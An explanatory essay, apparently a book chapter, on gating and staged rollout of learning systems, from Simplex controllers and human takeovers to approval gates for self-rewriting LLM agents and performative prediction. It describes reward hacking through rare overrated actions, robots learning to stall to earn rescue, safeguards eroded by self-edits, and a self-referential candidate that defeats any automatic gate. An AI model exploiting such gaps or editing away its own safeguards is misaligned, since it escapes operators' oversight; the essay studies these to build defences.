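An update can stay within a perfectly enforced trust region and still make the policy much more dangerous. Suppose the arm's old policy swings into the aisle where people walk once in a million picks, or once every ten days at 100,000 picks a day. TRPO's limit of 0.01 would allow one update to raise this to almost 1 percent of picks, or nearly 1,000 swings a day. The much stricter α of 0.0016 would still allow about 160 a day. The bound on performance doesn't prevent this if the reward penalises a swing only as a slow pick.

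Errors in the reward encourage such changes. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Kwa and colleagues showing that KL penalties can fail when a reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. The agent then gains a lot of reward by making a few overrated actions slightly more likely, and such a small change incurs only a small penalty.

A limit on ratios protects better against rare acts. With a strictly enforced limit of 1.2, one update could raise the rate of swings only from 1 to 1.2 in a million. That is still more than one swing every ten days, and a single swing could kill someone. An update that stays close to the old policy keeps its dangers as well as its skills. If an act must never happen, the operator has to block it, which requires knowing about it in advance.

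## Widening a robot's or vehicle's autonomy by stages

Nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a robot or car might do, so engineers can make the machine check continuously whether it could still return to safety, and take control away from a new behaviour while a safe return is still possible. They usually also widen what the machine may do in stages, starting with simulation, then shadow running, operation under a person who can take over, low-speed operation in restricted places, and finally wider use.

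A speed limit helps because it makes more situations recoverable. A vehicle's stopping distance is

distance = v · t + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 78 metres from 100 km/h. The place matters too. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse, but on a motorway another vehicle may hit a car that stops in its lane.

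### A trusted controller in reserve

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade control software while a plant keeps running. In one of the paper's examples, a factory never adopted a better process because the last change to its code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

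The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the output that most of them agreed on. This makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote them. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex pairs two different controllers. They need not give the same output, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. The trusted one can be simple and slow, while the new one may perform better but has no proof of safety. An upgrade has four steps:

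1. The system creates the new controller beside the old one.
2. The new controller receives real inputs and computes its outputs, which the system monitors but does not use.
3. The system waits for those outputs to settle.
4. It turns the old controller's output off and the new one's on.

Step 2 is a shadow run. Step 3 is a weak gate because a steady output can still be wrong. The main protection is a safety unit that sits between the new controller and the machine after promotion and can override the controller.

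Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep upright, and invited the audience to put bugs into the new controller. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied it to a process used to make semiconductors in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used Simplex to control a real pendulum with a neural network. The pendulum's state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they are changing. The researchers computed an instability index

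V = xᵀPx

where P is a matrix of fixed numbers. It is zero when the pole is upright and still, and grows with the square of the distance from that state. They chose P so that, according to their model, the safe controller can recover the pole from any state where V is below 1.

The network controls the motor while V stays below 1. When V reaches 1, the monitor gives control to the safe controller, which keeps it until V falls below 0.1. The pole is then about 32 percent as far from balance as it was when V reached 1, since √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

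In a demonstration, the researchers pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The safe controller took over and steadied it before the network resumed. The monitor also switches to the safe controller if the network responds too late. The control loop runs every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest response in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds.

A strict guarantee needs one more step. Let R be a set of states in which the safe controller can always keep the system. Before each action the monitor predicts the next state:

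- If the candidate's action would leave the system in R, the candidate acts.
- Otherwise the safe controller acts.

In both cases the next state is in R, so a system that starts in R never leaves it, however bad the candidate is. Unlike the statistical gates described earlier, this gate needs no evidence about the candidate. The candidate has full influence in most states but none at the edge of the safe region.

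Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks the pendulum's current state but makes no prediction, so one extreme command could in principle carry the pendulum from a safe state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. They accepted this risk because computing time was short, their estimate of the safe region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

### What the guarantee assumes

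The guarantee depends on a correct model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so that a Simplex design made for the healthy system no longer works. A worn brake could leave the warehouse arm unable to recover from some states that the monitor still treats as safe. Nesti and colleagues tested for such errors by varying the numbers in their model by 5 percent and simulating recovery from the edge of the safe region. Every simulated recovery succeeded, but they note that sampling cannot prove there are no exceptions.

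The monitor also needs correct information about the surroundings. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a monitor for self-driving vehicles calculates which positions the vehicle could reach, and switches to a safety controller if any of them overlap an obstacle or the positions another vehicle could reach. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the car will not brake even if the calculation is correct. Shields have the same weakness. Galesloot and colleagues note that all of a shield's guarantees rest on a model of the dangers.

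Finally, the fallback has to work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that it can be much less capable than the candidate. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

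For more complicated machines, it may be impossible to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops that requirement and relies on checks made while the system runs. One way is to let the candidate continue only while the system has a recovery path it has already checked. This replaces a proof covering every situation with a calculation about the current one, which must finish in time.

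Even when all these assumptions hold, a good record under the monitor is evidence about the candidate and the monitor together, so an operator who wants to remove the monitor has to look at how often it stepped in and why.

### Takeovers that also teach

In the original Simplex, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead retrain the neural network after a takeover and let it regain control. They tried this on a simulated rover and a controller for an artificial pancreas, among other systems.

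A human supervisor can fill the same role. In DAgger, described earlier, the learner acts and an expert labels the situations it reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, identify two practical problems: the expert has to label every situation, and people steer badly when the car does not respond to their steering.

Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the learner's steering differs too much from the expert's:

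hand over if (learner's steering angle − expert's steering angle)² > τ

In SafeDAgger, the expert takes over the driving in some situations, and the learner trains on those situations. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and drove more laps without a crash.

This gate is much weaker than the one in Simplex. It predicts disagreement instead of checking whether recovery is possible, even though a small steering error matters more beside a wall than on an open road. The measure also ignores braking, so a learner that steers correctly but fails to brake for a car ahead would pass.

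Later methods changed who decides on a takeover. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger leaves the decision to the human supervisor, while ThriftyDAgger bases it on how unfamiliar and risky the situation is. Sirius treats each takeover as a sign of how much the person trusts the robot, and weights the training data accordingly.

If g is the probability that the person takes over, the system's behaviour is

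g · (person's policy) + (1 − g) · (robot's policy)

This is the probation formula with λ = 1 − g. The robot's influence grows automatically as the person intervenes less.

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that trains a two-armed robot while it works. A person watches and takes over through a virtual-reality controller when necessary. The robot learns from both its own movements and the person's, each labelled by who performed it. TIDE produces a new version of the policy after every five successful attempts, and the robot switches to it at the start of a later attempt, so each attempt uses only one version.

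No test checks whether the new version is better than the old one. The supervisor is the only protection against a bad update, which may be acceptable for folding towels or packing a chain into a box, two of the four tasks. Each training session took less than an hour. In tests without takeovers, the trained policy did better than the starting policy and better than one trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations. It did about as well as a policy trained after a session in which the robot's policy stayed fixed, so updating during the session made improvements available sooner but did not clearly improve the final policy.

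Data from takeovers are not always good for training. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites work by Li and colleagues in which a mismatch between the robot's pose and the operator's caused sudden jumps at the takeover and worse behaviour afterwards. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, discards the start of each takeover when it trains a shared policy from human corrections.

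### When people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured what prompts people to take over from a robot. Eight people each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The researchers separately trained a good policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge every action.

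Many simulations of human supervisors assume that people react to a bad action. The data did not fit this. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was progress. People tended to take over when the estimated chance of success had stopped rising, or had fallen, over a number of steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues model this as

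chance of takeover = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

where V is the estimated value of the robot's situation, δ is the least progress that satisfies the person, and α is the higher of the two chances. They used this model to rank six learning methods in simulation, and the order matched the ranking with real users exactly.

People's corrections were also worse than both the good policy's actions and full demonstrations by the same kind of person. Sometimes the person preferred another solution, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right.

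The researchers' own method therefore treats a correction as a suggestion and gives the robot a bonus for the actions a person took. This creates a risk. An ordinary critic, the network that estimates future reward, would pass part of the bonus back to whatever the robot did before the takeover, so the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. Q-OIL avoids this by using two critics. One learns only from the task's reward. The other adds the bonus for the present step but takes its estimate of the future from the first:

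target = task reward + bonus + γ · (first critic's estimate for the next situation)

The bonus then applies only to the corrections. In simulation and on real robots, the method's success rate was 10 to 50 percent higher than those of competing methods.

### Fewer takeovers may not mean a better robot

The *Q-OIL* results suggest that supervisors often take over out of impatience, which is one reason to be cautious about widening a robot's autonomy once takeovers become rare. A supervisor may take over many times from a robot that hesitates harmlessly but never from one that moves quickly and smoothly into a mistake.

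The takeover rate also depends on the supervisor's attention. Suppose the warehouse arm makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 picks and an alert supervisor prevents 9 of them. A month later the arm still makes 10 such mistakes in 1,000 picks, but the supervisor has grown used to it and prevents only 5. The takeover rate has fallen by almost half, while harmful mistakes have risen from 1 to 5.

Human takeovers can fall because another system intervenes instead. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 percent fewer human interventions than earlier methods and an 8.6 percent higher average success rate on real robots. Most interventions now come from a second model that detects unproductive behaviour and steers the robot back. This saves people's time, but it does not show that the robot's own policy needs 57 percent less help.

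The unit used to measure human takeovers also matters. Gu and colleagues report the share of control steps during which a person is in charge, so one long takeover can count as much as many short ones. This share fell during their sessions, and they treat it only as a measure of the supervisor's workload. To measure the robot's own ability, they ran each policy 20 times on each task with no takeovers allowed. This is the right kind of test, but 20 runs are too few to rule out even fairly common failures.

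### Cars on public roads

California required companies testing self-driving cars to file public reports of *disengagements*, the occasions when the automated system gave up control or the safety driver took it. These counts are an unreliable way to compare companies, because one may test on quiet suburban streets and another in a city centre, and each has to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, but the result depends on how the simulator models other drivers' reactions.

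The state also issues permits by stage, with separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. Companies add stages of their own. Waymo's employees began riding on Phoenix freeways without a safety driver in January 2024, and the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in parts of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. These dates show the order of the stages but not the results Waymo required before each one.

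In 2019, Tesla engineers described a network running in shadow mode in customers' cars, where it predicted when a neighbouring car was about to cut in without affecting the driving. The cars sent back cases where the prediction had been wrong, and the engineers used them for more training. Shadow mode suits this task because the other car's movements soon confirm or refute the prediction. It gives much less information about whether braking for a predicted cut-in would have been wise.

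To judge such a programme, an outsider needs to know how the company chose the cases it examined, how many disagreements it found, and what result would have stopped a release. An outsider can't learn any of this from the distance a fleet has driven in shadow mode. Even miles driven without a human driver can rule out only fairly common failures, because measuring deaths requires very long distances.

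### Upgrading a simulated robot's skills

*Governed Capability Evolution* tests several stages together. Qin and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each of the three skills, they made 6 harmless upgrades and 8 faulty ones, for a total of 42 candidates. The faults included incompatible inputs, requests for wider permissions, erratic behaviour and damage to the robot's ability to recover.

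An initial check blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates and none of the 18 harmless ones. Later stages ran candidates in a sandbox and then in shadow mode. The sandbox made 60 percent of the detections at these stages and shadow running the other 40 percent:

| Fault detected | Sandbox, per run | Added by shadow running, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Drift towards breaking the robot's rules | 24 | 17 |
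| Stalling until time ran out | 18 | a few |
| Weaker recovery | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retrying | 0 | 8 |

Shadow running found every case of unstable retrying, in which a skill keeps repeating a failed attempt. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the "live" timing of the shadow stage. However, there were more detections than faulty candidates, so at least one candidate must have been counted more than once. The 40 percent is a share of detections, so the share of bad upgrades that only shadow running would catch may be quite different.

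The whole study, including the live stage, was simulated. This matters particularly for retrying. A robot retries after a failed attempt, but a candidate in a true shadow run attempts nothing, so the simulator had to supply the failure.

The simulation may have been very simple in places. Qin and colleagues say they used PyBullet, a physics simulator, and that evaluating a candidate takes 2 to 5 seconds. But they also report a "simulated environment" in which a shadow run takes about 4 milliseconds, which leaves little time to simulate physics. The paper also gives different numbers of runs and rounds in different sections.

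In the main comparison, which had 15 runs of 6 upgrade rounds each, installing every upgrade immediately led to unsafe activations in 60 percent of cases by the last round. The full staged process led to none. Final task success rates were 72.9 percent with immediate upgrades, 67.4 percent with the staged process and 65.5 percent with no upgrades. The difference between the first two rates could be due to chance, and the staged process's small gain over no upgrades is weak evidence that it preserved the benefits of new skills.

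The researchers planted the faults themselves, and most were kinds their checks look for. They acknowledge that faults arising naturally from training would be a harder test. A system for upgrading real robots would also need better rollback. When they disturbed the robot after an upgrade, about one rollback in five failed to restore safe operation. This was in a simulator, which can reset an arm instantly, whereas a real arm may be holding a package.

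## Gates for agents that rewrite their own skills and instructions

The researchers supplied the upgrades in that simulation, but many language-model agents write their own. After the agent finishes a task, a language model reads the record of what happened and writes a lesson as text or code. Software later adds the lesson to the agent's *context*, the text that the model reads before it acts. The lesson changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

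*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade. It keeps a user profile, a file of long-term memories and a collection of *skills*, which are packages of instructions that may include scripts and reference documents. When a request arrives, the software searches for a matching skill and adds it to the context. A separate process reviews finished sessions, updates the profile and memories, and proposes changes to the skills. In the open-source version, a skill changes only after the user approves the proposal.

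Many agents have no such gate. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, point out that agents usually store every new skill and use it from the next step on. An untested lesson from a single task can affect all later ones.

### Three tiers for new skills

Shang and colleagues, who work at Tencent, built a gate that a skill has to pass before the agent can read it:

1. A new skill starts *cold*. The system stores it, but the agent cannot see it.
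2. To become *warm*, the skill has to pass three checks by itself. A program checks its format. The agent attempts a set of held-out tasks with and without the skill, and its success rate must not fall. A language model then looks for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with existing skills.
3. To become *hot*, the skill has to help in combination with others. The system starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the warm skill that most improves the agent's success rate on the held-out tasks. It stops when no remaining skill improves it.
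4. Only hot skills enter the agent's context.

A cold skill, like a candidate in shadow mode, has no influence. But it produces no outputs to log, as a shadow candidate does, because no agent reads it, so all the evidence has to come from the held-out tasks.

The joint test is necessary because harmless skills can conflict. Suppose one skill has the agent save its intermediate results in a temporary folder, and another has it empty that folder after each step. Either could be useful alone, but an agent that follows both will delete results it still needs.

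### Results with and without the gate

The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of hard tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The agent wrote skills from 50 tasks over five rounds. The gate used 14 other tasks, and the researchers set aside another 25 for a final test. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46 percent of the 50 tasks.

| Round | Success without gate | Skills in use | Success with gate | Skills in use |
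|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

New skills added without the gate helped at first and then did harm. The gated agent improved in every round and ended with about a fifth as many skills as the ungated one.

These scores come from the same tasks the agent used to write its skills, so they probably overstate how well it would do on new ones. The 95 percent confidence intervals are also about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues base their argument on the different shapes of the two curves, but they report only one series of rounds for each.

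On the 25 final tasks, the gated skills raised the success rate from 32 to 44 percent, a gain of three tasks. The comparison of gated and ungated skills on new tasks used a different benchmark of 200 shorter exercises. The agent solved 57.5 percent of these with the hand-written skills, 65.5 percent with the 179 ungated skills and 69 percent with the 37 gated ones. The gap between gated and ungated skills was 22 points in the main experiment but only 3.5 here, or seven exercises, which could be chance. Shang and colleagues think bad skills do less damage in short exercises because the agent uses fewer skills.

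Final success fell from 72 percent when any one check was removed. It was 62 percent without the with-and-without test, 64 without joint selection, 68 without the language-model reviewer and 70 without the format check. This ranking of the checks is plausible, but differences of this size could be chance.

Even the most useful check is coarse. With 14 held-out tasks, each task counts for about 7 percentage points of the score, so a skill that makes the agent slightly worse can easily pass. The researchers say the gate adds little computation because only the reviewer needs an extra call to a language model, but this leaves out the calls the agent makes while attempting the held-out tasks.

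### Deleting a bad skill later

A language model writes new skills with the existing ones in its context, so it can copy a flawed skill's mistake into new ones. In one case, the agent wrote a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and a round later derived two more skills from it. After the researchers deleted the original, the other two remained, and the agent still failed 4 of 7 Git tasks.

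By round 5, the ungated agent had lost 12.3 points from its peak. Deleting the 8 skills the researchers had identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 points. Deleting all the skills descended from those 8 as well raised the recovery to 6.7 points, but few systems could trace these descendants, because few record which skills the model was reading when it wrote a new one.

Shang and colleagues conclude that the damage is irreversible. That seems right if the only remedy is deleting individual skills, but an operator who had saved the whole collection after round 3 could restore that copy. Since the model's weights had not changed, the agent should then do about as well as it did at its peak. The operator would lose any useful lessons the agent had learned since.

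### Judging a lesson by its wording

*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes SkillPivot, which revises existing skills. It finds the step where a failed attempt went wrong and has a stronger model continue from there. If the stronger model succeeds, SkillPivot turns the difference between the two endings into a small edit to the skill.

In the final check, called a regression gate, a language model reads the old and new versions of the skill, without rerunning any tasks. It gives two scores between 0 and 1, one for whether the edit keeps the useful old rules and one for whether the new rule applies beyond the failures that prompted it. The edit takes effect if both scores are above 0.5.

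SkillPivot's average success rate rose from 53.2 to 59.4 percent after it learned from six groups of questions in ToolQA, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The gate may have contributed little to this gain, because the agent did slightly better without it on some groups. Feng and colleagues argue that the review helps later, as bad edits accumulate, but this comparison provides no long-run evidence. An instruction that reads well can still do harm, which may be why testing behaviour mattered more than reviewing text in the Tencent experiment.

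### Robot agents in a simulator

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter gate for a robot agent that proposes changes to its own instructions. A change must comply with fixed safety rules and satisfy a reviewer that did not help write it. It must then reproduce the original success in a simulator and improve results on held-out tasks without causing new violations.

No change passed the gate. With instructions extracted from successful runs, for example, the agent succeeded in 1 of 30 held-out attempts, compared with 4 of 30 without them. The gate rejected changes that did not help, but the experiment does not show whether it would accept a good one. In two of the studies, the unmodified agent succeeded in only 4 of 60 held-out attempts, so even a good change would often fail to reproduce a success.

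Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, had more success with a simulated arm that rearranges objects on a table. Their agent may rewrite two parts of its instructions: general rules, which may not contain numbers, and facts about the robot, which must cite a measurement. After a program checks these requirements, the agent attempts 24 validation tasks three times each with the old text and again with the new one. The new text replaces the old one if the agent succeeds in at least 3 more of the 72 attempts and the arm makes no more contacts with the table than it did under the old text. This gate is lenient, since a text with no real effect would pass about 28 percent of the time.

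The agent could call its language model at most 14 times per task. At first it completed 42 of 99 attempts at unfamiliar kinds of task. In five runs with later versions of the method, it completed 60 to 84 using the texts that passed the gate. A simpler system that kept every rewrite fell to 24, although it also lacked several other features. The agent improved mainly by fitting more movements into each call.

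All seven table contacts in held-out attempts happened with improved texts, though the original text led to fewer grasps and so had fewer chances to cause a contact. In every contact, the same part of a gripper finger touched the table first. That part sits 12 millimetres below the gripper's tip, but the robot's tools report only the tip's position, so the agent could not measure the clearance. The rule against unmeasured facts then kept it from writing down a number. Yang and Xu recommend building the clearance limit into the software that moves the arm, where the agent cannot change it.

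The researchers also let the agent rewrite its method for writing lessons. One new method passed its gate and did better than the old one in fresh runs, but each method had only three runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The new method's lessons caused two table contacts, while the old method's caused none, so the new method failed the safety standard the researchers had set in advance.

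### Small losses that add up

A gate that compares each candidate only with the version now in use can approve a long series of small losses. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse this problem for systems that handle several types of task. Their gate approves an edit if it meets two conditions:

average score − current version's average score ≥ τ

score on each task type ≥ that type's anchor − η

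The name TAME stands for the gate's four components:

- The *tolerance*, η, is how far a task type may fall below its anchor.
- The *anchor* is the reference score for each task type. An *incumbent* anchor is the current version's score, a *start* anchor is the score at the beginning, and a *record* anchor is the best score measured so far in an approved version.
- The *margin*, τ, is the smallest gain in the average that counts.
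- The *evaluation data* are the questions used for scoring, preferably ones that the program writing the edits has never seen.

Suppose there are two task types, the tolerance is 0.05, the margin is 0.01 and all measurements are exact. Each edit lowers the first type by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.07:

| Approved edits | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
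| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

With an incumbent anchor, which compares each edit with the current version, all 14 edits pass. The average score rises by 0.14, but the score on the first task type falls by 0.70. With a start anchor, which compares each edit with the starting version, the first edit passes. The second fails because it would lower the first task type's score to 0.90, more than 0.05 below its starting score of 1.00, so the loss on that task type stops at 0.05.

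The chain ends at 14 because the second type cannot score above 1. In general, a chain of k such edits is possible if

k · (η + 2τ) ≤ 1

A smaller margin allows a longer chain of edits. At a margin of 0.001, 19 edits could lower the first type's score by 0.95. An incumbent anchor has the same weakness as a trust region, which limits each step but not the total distance.

### What the anchor guarantees

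Real scores are estimates, so Hamm and Zhang's theorems allow for error. Their first theorem shows that if the margin is larger than the possible error in the measured gain, every approved edit raises the true average, and the system never returns to a version with the same scores as one it has replaced.

The second theorem concerns the anchor. With a start anchor, no task type ever falls more than

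η + 2ε

below its true starting score, where ε is the largest error in any single measured score. With a record anchor, the same limit applies to a fall from the type's best level. The error counts twice because the gate may have scored the starting version too low and the new one too high. Both theorems hold with a chosen probability, whatever method produces the edits. High-confidence policy improvement also compares a candidate with a fixed baseline, but this guarantee covers every task type in every version that the system uses during a run.

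The guarantee needs a lot of data to be useful. For a run with six task types, 50 decisions, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, 100 fresh questions per type at each decision give an ε of about 0.22. The guarantee then still allows a type's score to fall by about 0.50, half the scale. With 10,000 questions per type at each decision, the allowed fall is about 0.095, but the run uses 500,000 questions of each type.

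Reusing the questions can reduce this number if the program writing the edits is told only whether each edit passed. A yes or no reveals little about the questions, so the program can do little to fit its edits to them. In the same example, with at most five approvals, one set of about 30,000 questions per type would give the same limit as the 500,000. This guarantee no longer applies if the program also receives the scores.

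### Lost task types in practice

Hamm and Zhang tested the anchors on a small language model that rewrote its own instructions for six types of mathematical problem, such as long sums and simple geometry. Each run had 50 proposed edits. They counted a type as lost if its score ever fell more than 0.2 below its starting score.

This happened in 13 of 30 runs without an anchor, and in none of 30 with a start or record anchor. Each time a loss first appeared, the average score was above its starting level. In one run, the first approved edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61, while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. By the end of the runs, later edits had brought all of the affected scores back to within 0.2 of their starting levels. A test of the final version would therefore have missed these losses, but users of a real service would have experienced them.

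The incumbent anchor also lost no type in 15 runs, but these runs had about four approved edits each, which left little time for losses to accumulate. In simulated problems with 300 proposed edits and strong conflict between types, the incumbent anchor lost a type in 20 to 58 percent of runs, compared with less than 1 percent for the start and record anchors.

The protection reduces improvement somewhat. A rule that kept any edit with a better measured average gained 0.44, while the gate gained 0.37 with a start anchor and 0.34 with a record anchor. A record anchor can also stop progress, because it may reject a useful edit that loses part of an earlier gain.

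Those experiments used 100 questions per type and a margin too small for the theorems to apply. When the researchers enforced the theorems' conditions in simulation, 100 questions per type required a margin of 0.19, and only one edit passed in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 questions per type and moderate conflict, the gate with a start anchor achieved 86 percent of the improvement possible with perfect measurement.

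Two further tests show why the other components matter. In the first, which started from instructions that were already good, a gate without a margin let the average fall by more than 0.02 in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 edits it approved brought no gain. With a margin, the average never fell that far. In the second, the measured gain was 0.068 too high when the system reused 10 questions per type and showed them to the model that wrote the edits. Hiding the questions reduced the error to 0.046, and using 40 per type reduced it to about 0.01.

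### Safeguards that no test would miss

An anchor protects only what the tests measure. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies agents that have several safeguards against the same harm. Suppose two instructions each forbid an agent to use passwords it finds. If an edit deletes one, the other still prevents the harm and no score changes, so the gate does not block the edit. The agent is as safe as before, but deleting the other instruction could now make it dangerous.

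The researchers ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules, in simulated settings where an agent could misuse credentials or destroy data while cleaning up. To measure the hidden loss, they tested all 16 combinations of four safeguards and counted how many more could fail before harm appeared. Twenty safeguards would have more than a million combinations. For known dangers, an operator can avoid the problem by keeping the safeguards outside the text the agent may edit, as Yang and Xu recommend for the gripper.

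### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

More data can make both kinds of error rarer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could avoid both entirely. They call a gate *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. They prove that if candidates can be any program, including programs that refer to themselves, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

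The proof uses a very simple task, in which a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and otherwise scores 0. The baseline outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

1. It asks the gate whether to replace the baseline with the candidate itself. A classic theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.
2. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0. The gate has then accepted a candidate that is no better than the baseline.
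3. If the gate refuses, the candidate outputs 1. The gate has then refused an improvement.

The gate is wrong in both cases. Moser and colleagues extend the result to a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and they checked the main proofs by computer.

Randomising the gate, hiding it or giving it a memory does not get around the theorem. No randomised gate can keep its error rate to a third or less, because a program could then run it on every sequence of coin tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would make a perfect gate without randomness. Hiding the gate makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists, and an agent may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. A gate with a memory fails because for every state of its memory there is a candidate that defeats it. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults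 a person, but that does not guarantee that the person will judge correctly.

This is a worst-case result, closely related to a 1953 theorem about what programs can determine about other programs. It does not rule out useful gates. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can be sound by refusing everything or complete by accepting everything. A gate can do better by accepting only candidates with a proof of improvement. This makes it sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements that have no such proof.

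### Limits that restore a guarantee

A perfect gate becomes possible if its designer limits the running time of each test, the number of proposals and the time allowed to produce each one. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would exceed its time limit.

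The guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the true score falls. For example, an agent that can solve ten tasks but exceeds the limit on each has a measured score of 0 and a true score of 10. If an update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another, the measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. A gate that judged the measured score perfectly would approve five such updates in a row, leaving both scores at 5.

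A start anchor would not stop this decline, even with a separate check on each task. The tasks that the agent loses had a measured score of 0 from the beginning, so no measured score ever falls. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

### Learning after promotion

An agent that keeps learning after its release gradually becomes different from the version that people tested. After several months it may have hundreds of memories and skills that it lacked during testing, and testers cannot easily simulate months of experience before release. Even if a gate checked each addition, nobody has tested the agent with all of them together.

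If an agent stores its lessons as text, the operator can read them, limit their number and restore an earlier copy. If it learns by changing its weights, the operator can still restore an earlier copy, but nobody can read what the agent has learned. When many copies of an agent share one memory, a bad lesson can reach all of them at once, much as Cloudflare's faulty file reached every server.

The underlying model may also change. Yang and Xu gave one of their improved texts to a different language model, which completed 13 of 99 attempts, compared with 21 using the original text. It often got the height wrong when applying a rule for computing the height of a grasp. But the Tencent skills helped all five models tested. A skill that helps one model may therefore not help another, so an operator who upgrades the model has reason to test the skills again.

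Stopping all learning after release would keep the tested version in place, but its lessons may go out of date, as happened to the frozen controller in the training experiment described earlier. The alternative is to repeat the release tests at intervals on the current agent, including its accumulated memory, and compare the results with those at release. A decline that the tests can detect may then go unnoticed for as long as the interval between them. A new ability can still bring a new kind of failure that the release tests don't cover.

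## What changes when predictions begin to steer events

A candidate model can also fail after promotion without changing. In a silent trial, doctors do not see the model's predictions. After promotion they do, and they may treat patients differently, which changes outcomes. The model's record from the trial may then be a poor guide to its effects.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

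An ordinary test scores a model on fixed data. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that result from using it:

performative risk = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that follow when people act on its predictions.

In an invented example, a model predicts a default rate f for a group of borrowers, and the bank charges them more interest as f rises. The true default rate is then

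true rate = 0.16 + 0.2 × f

At the lowest interest rate, 16 percent of the group default, and the model learns to predict 16 percent. Once the bank sets interest by this prediction, 19.2 percent default. Retraining raises the prediction to 19.2 percent, which raises the true rate again, and with further retraining both settle at 20 percent. The model is then *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces, so more retraining leaves it unchanged. Its predictions appear perfectly accurate, but four in every 100 borrowers default only because the bank used those predictions to set their interest.

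A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest error either. If the model predicted 10 percent, 18 percent would default, and the average squared error would be 0.154 instead of 0.160. The prediction would be too low, but more borrowers would repay their cheaper loans, making the group easier to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor the smallest performative risk implies the other.

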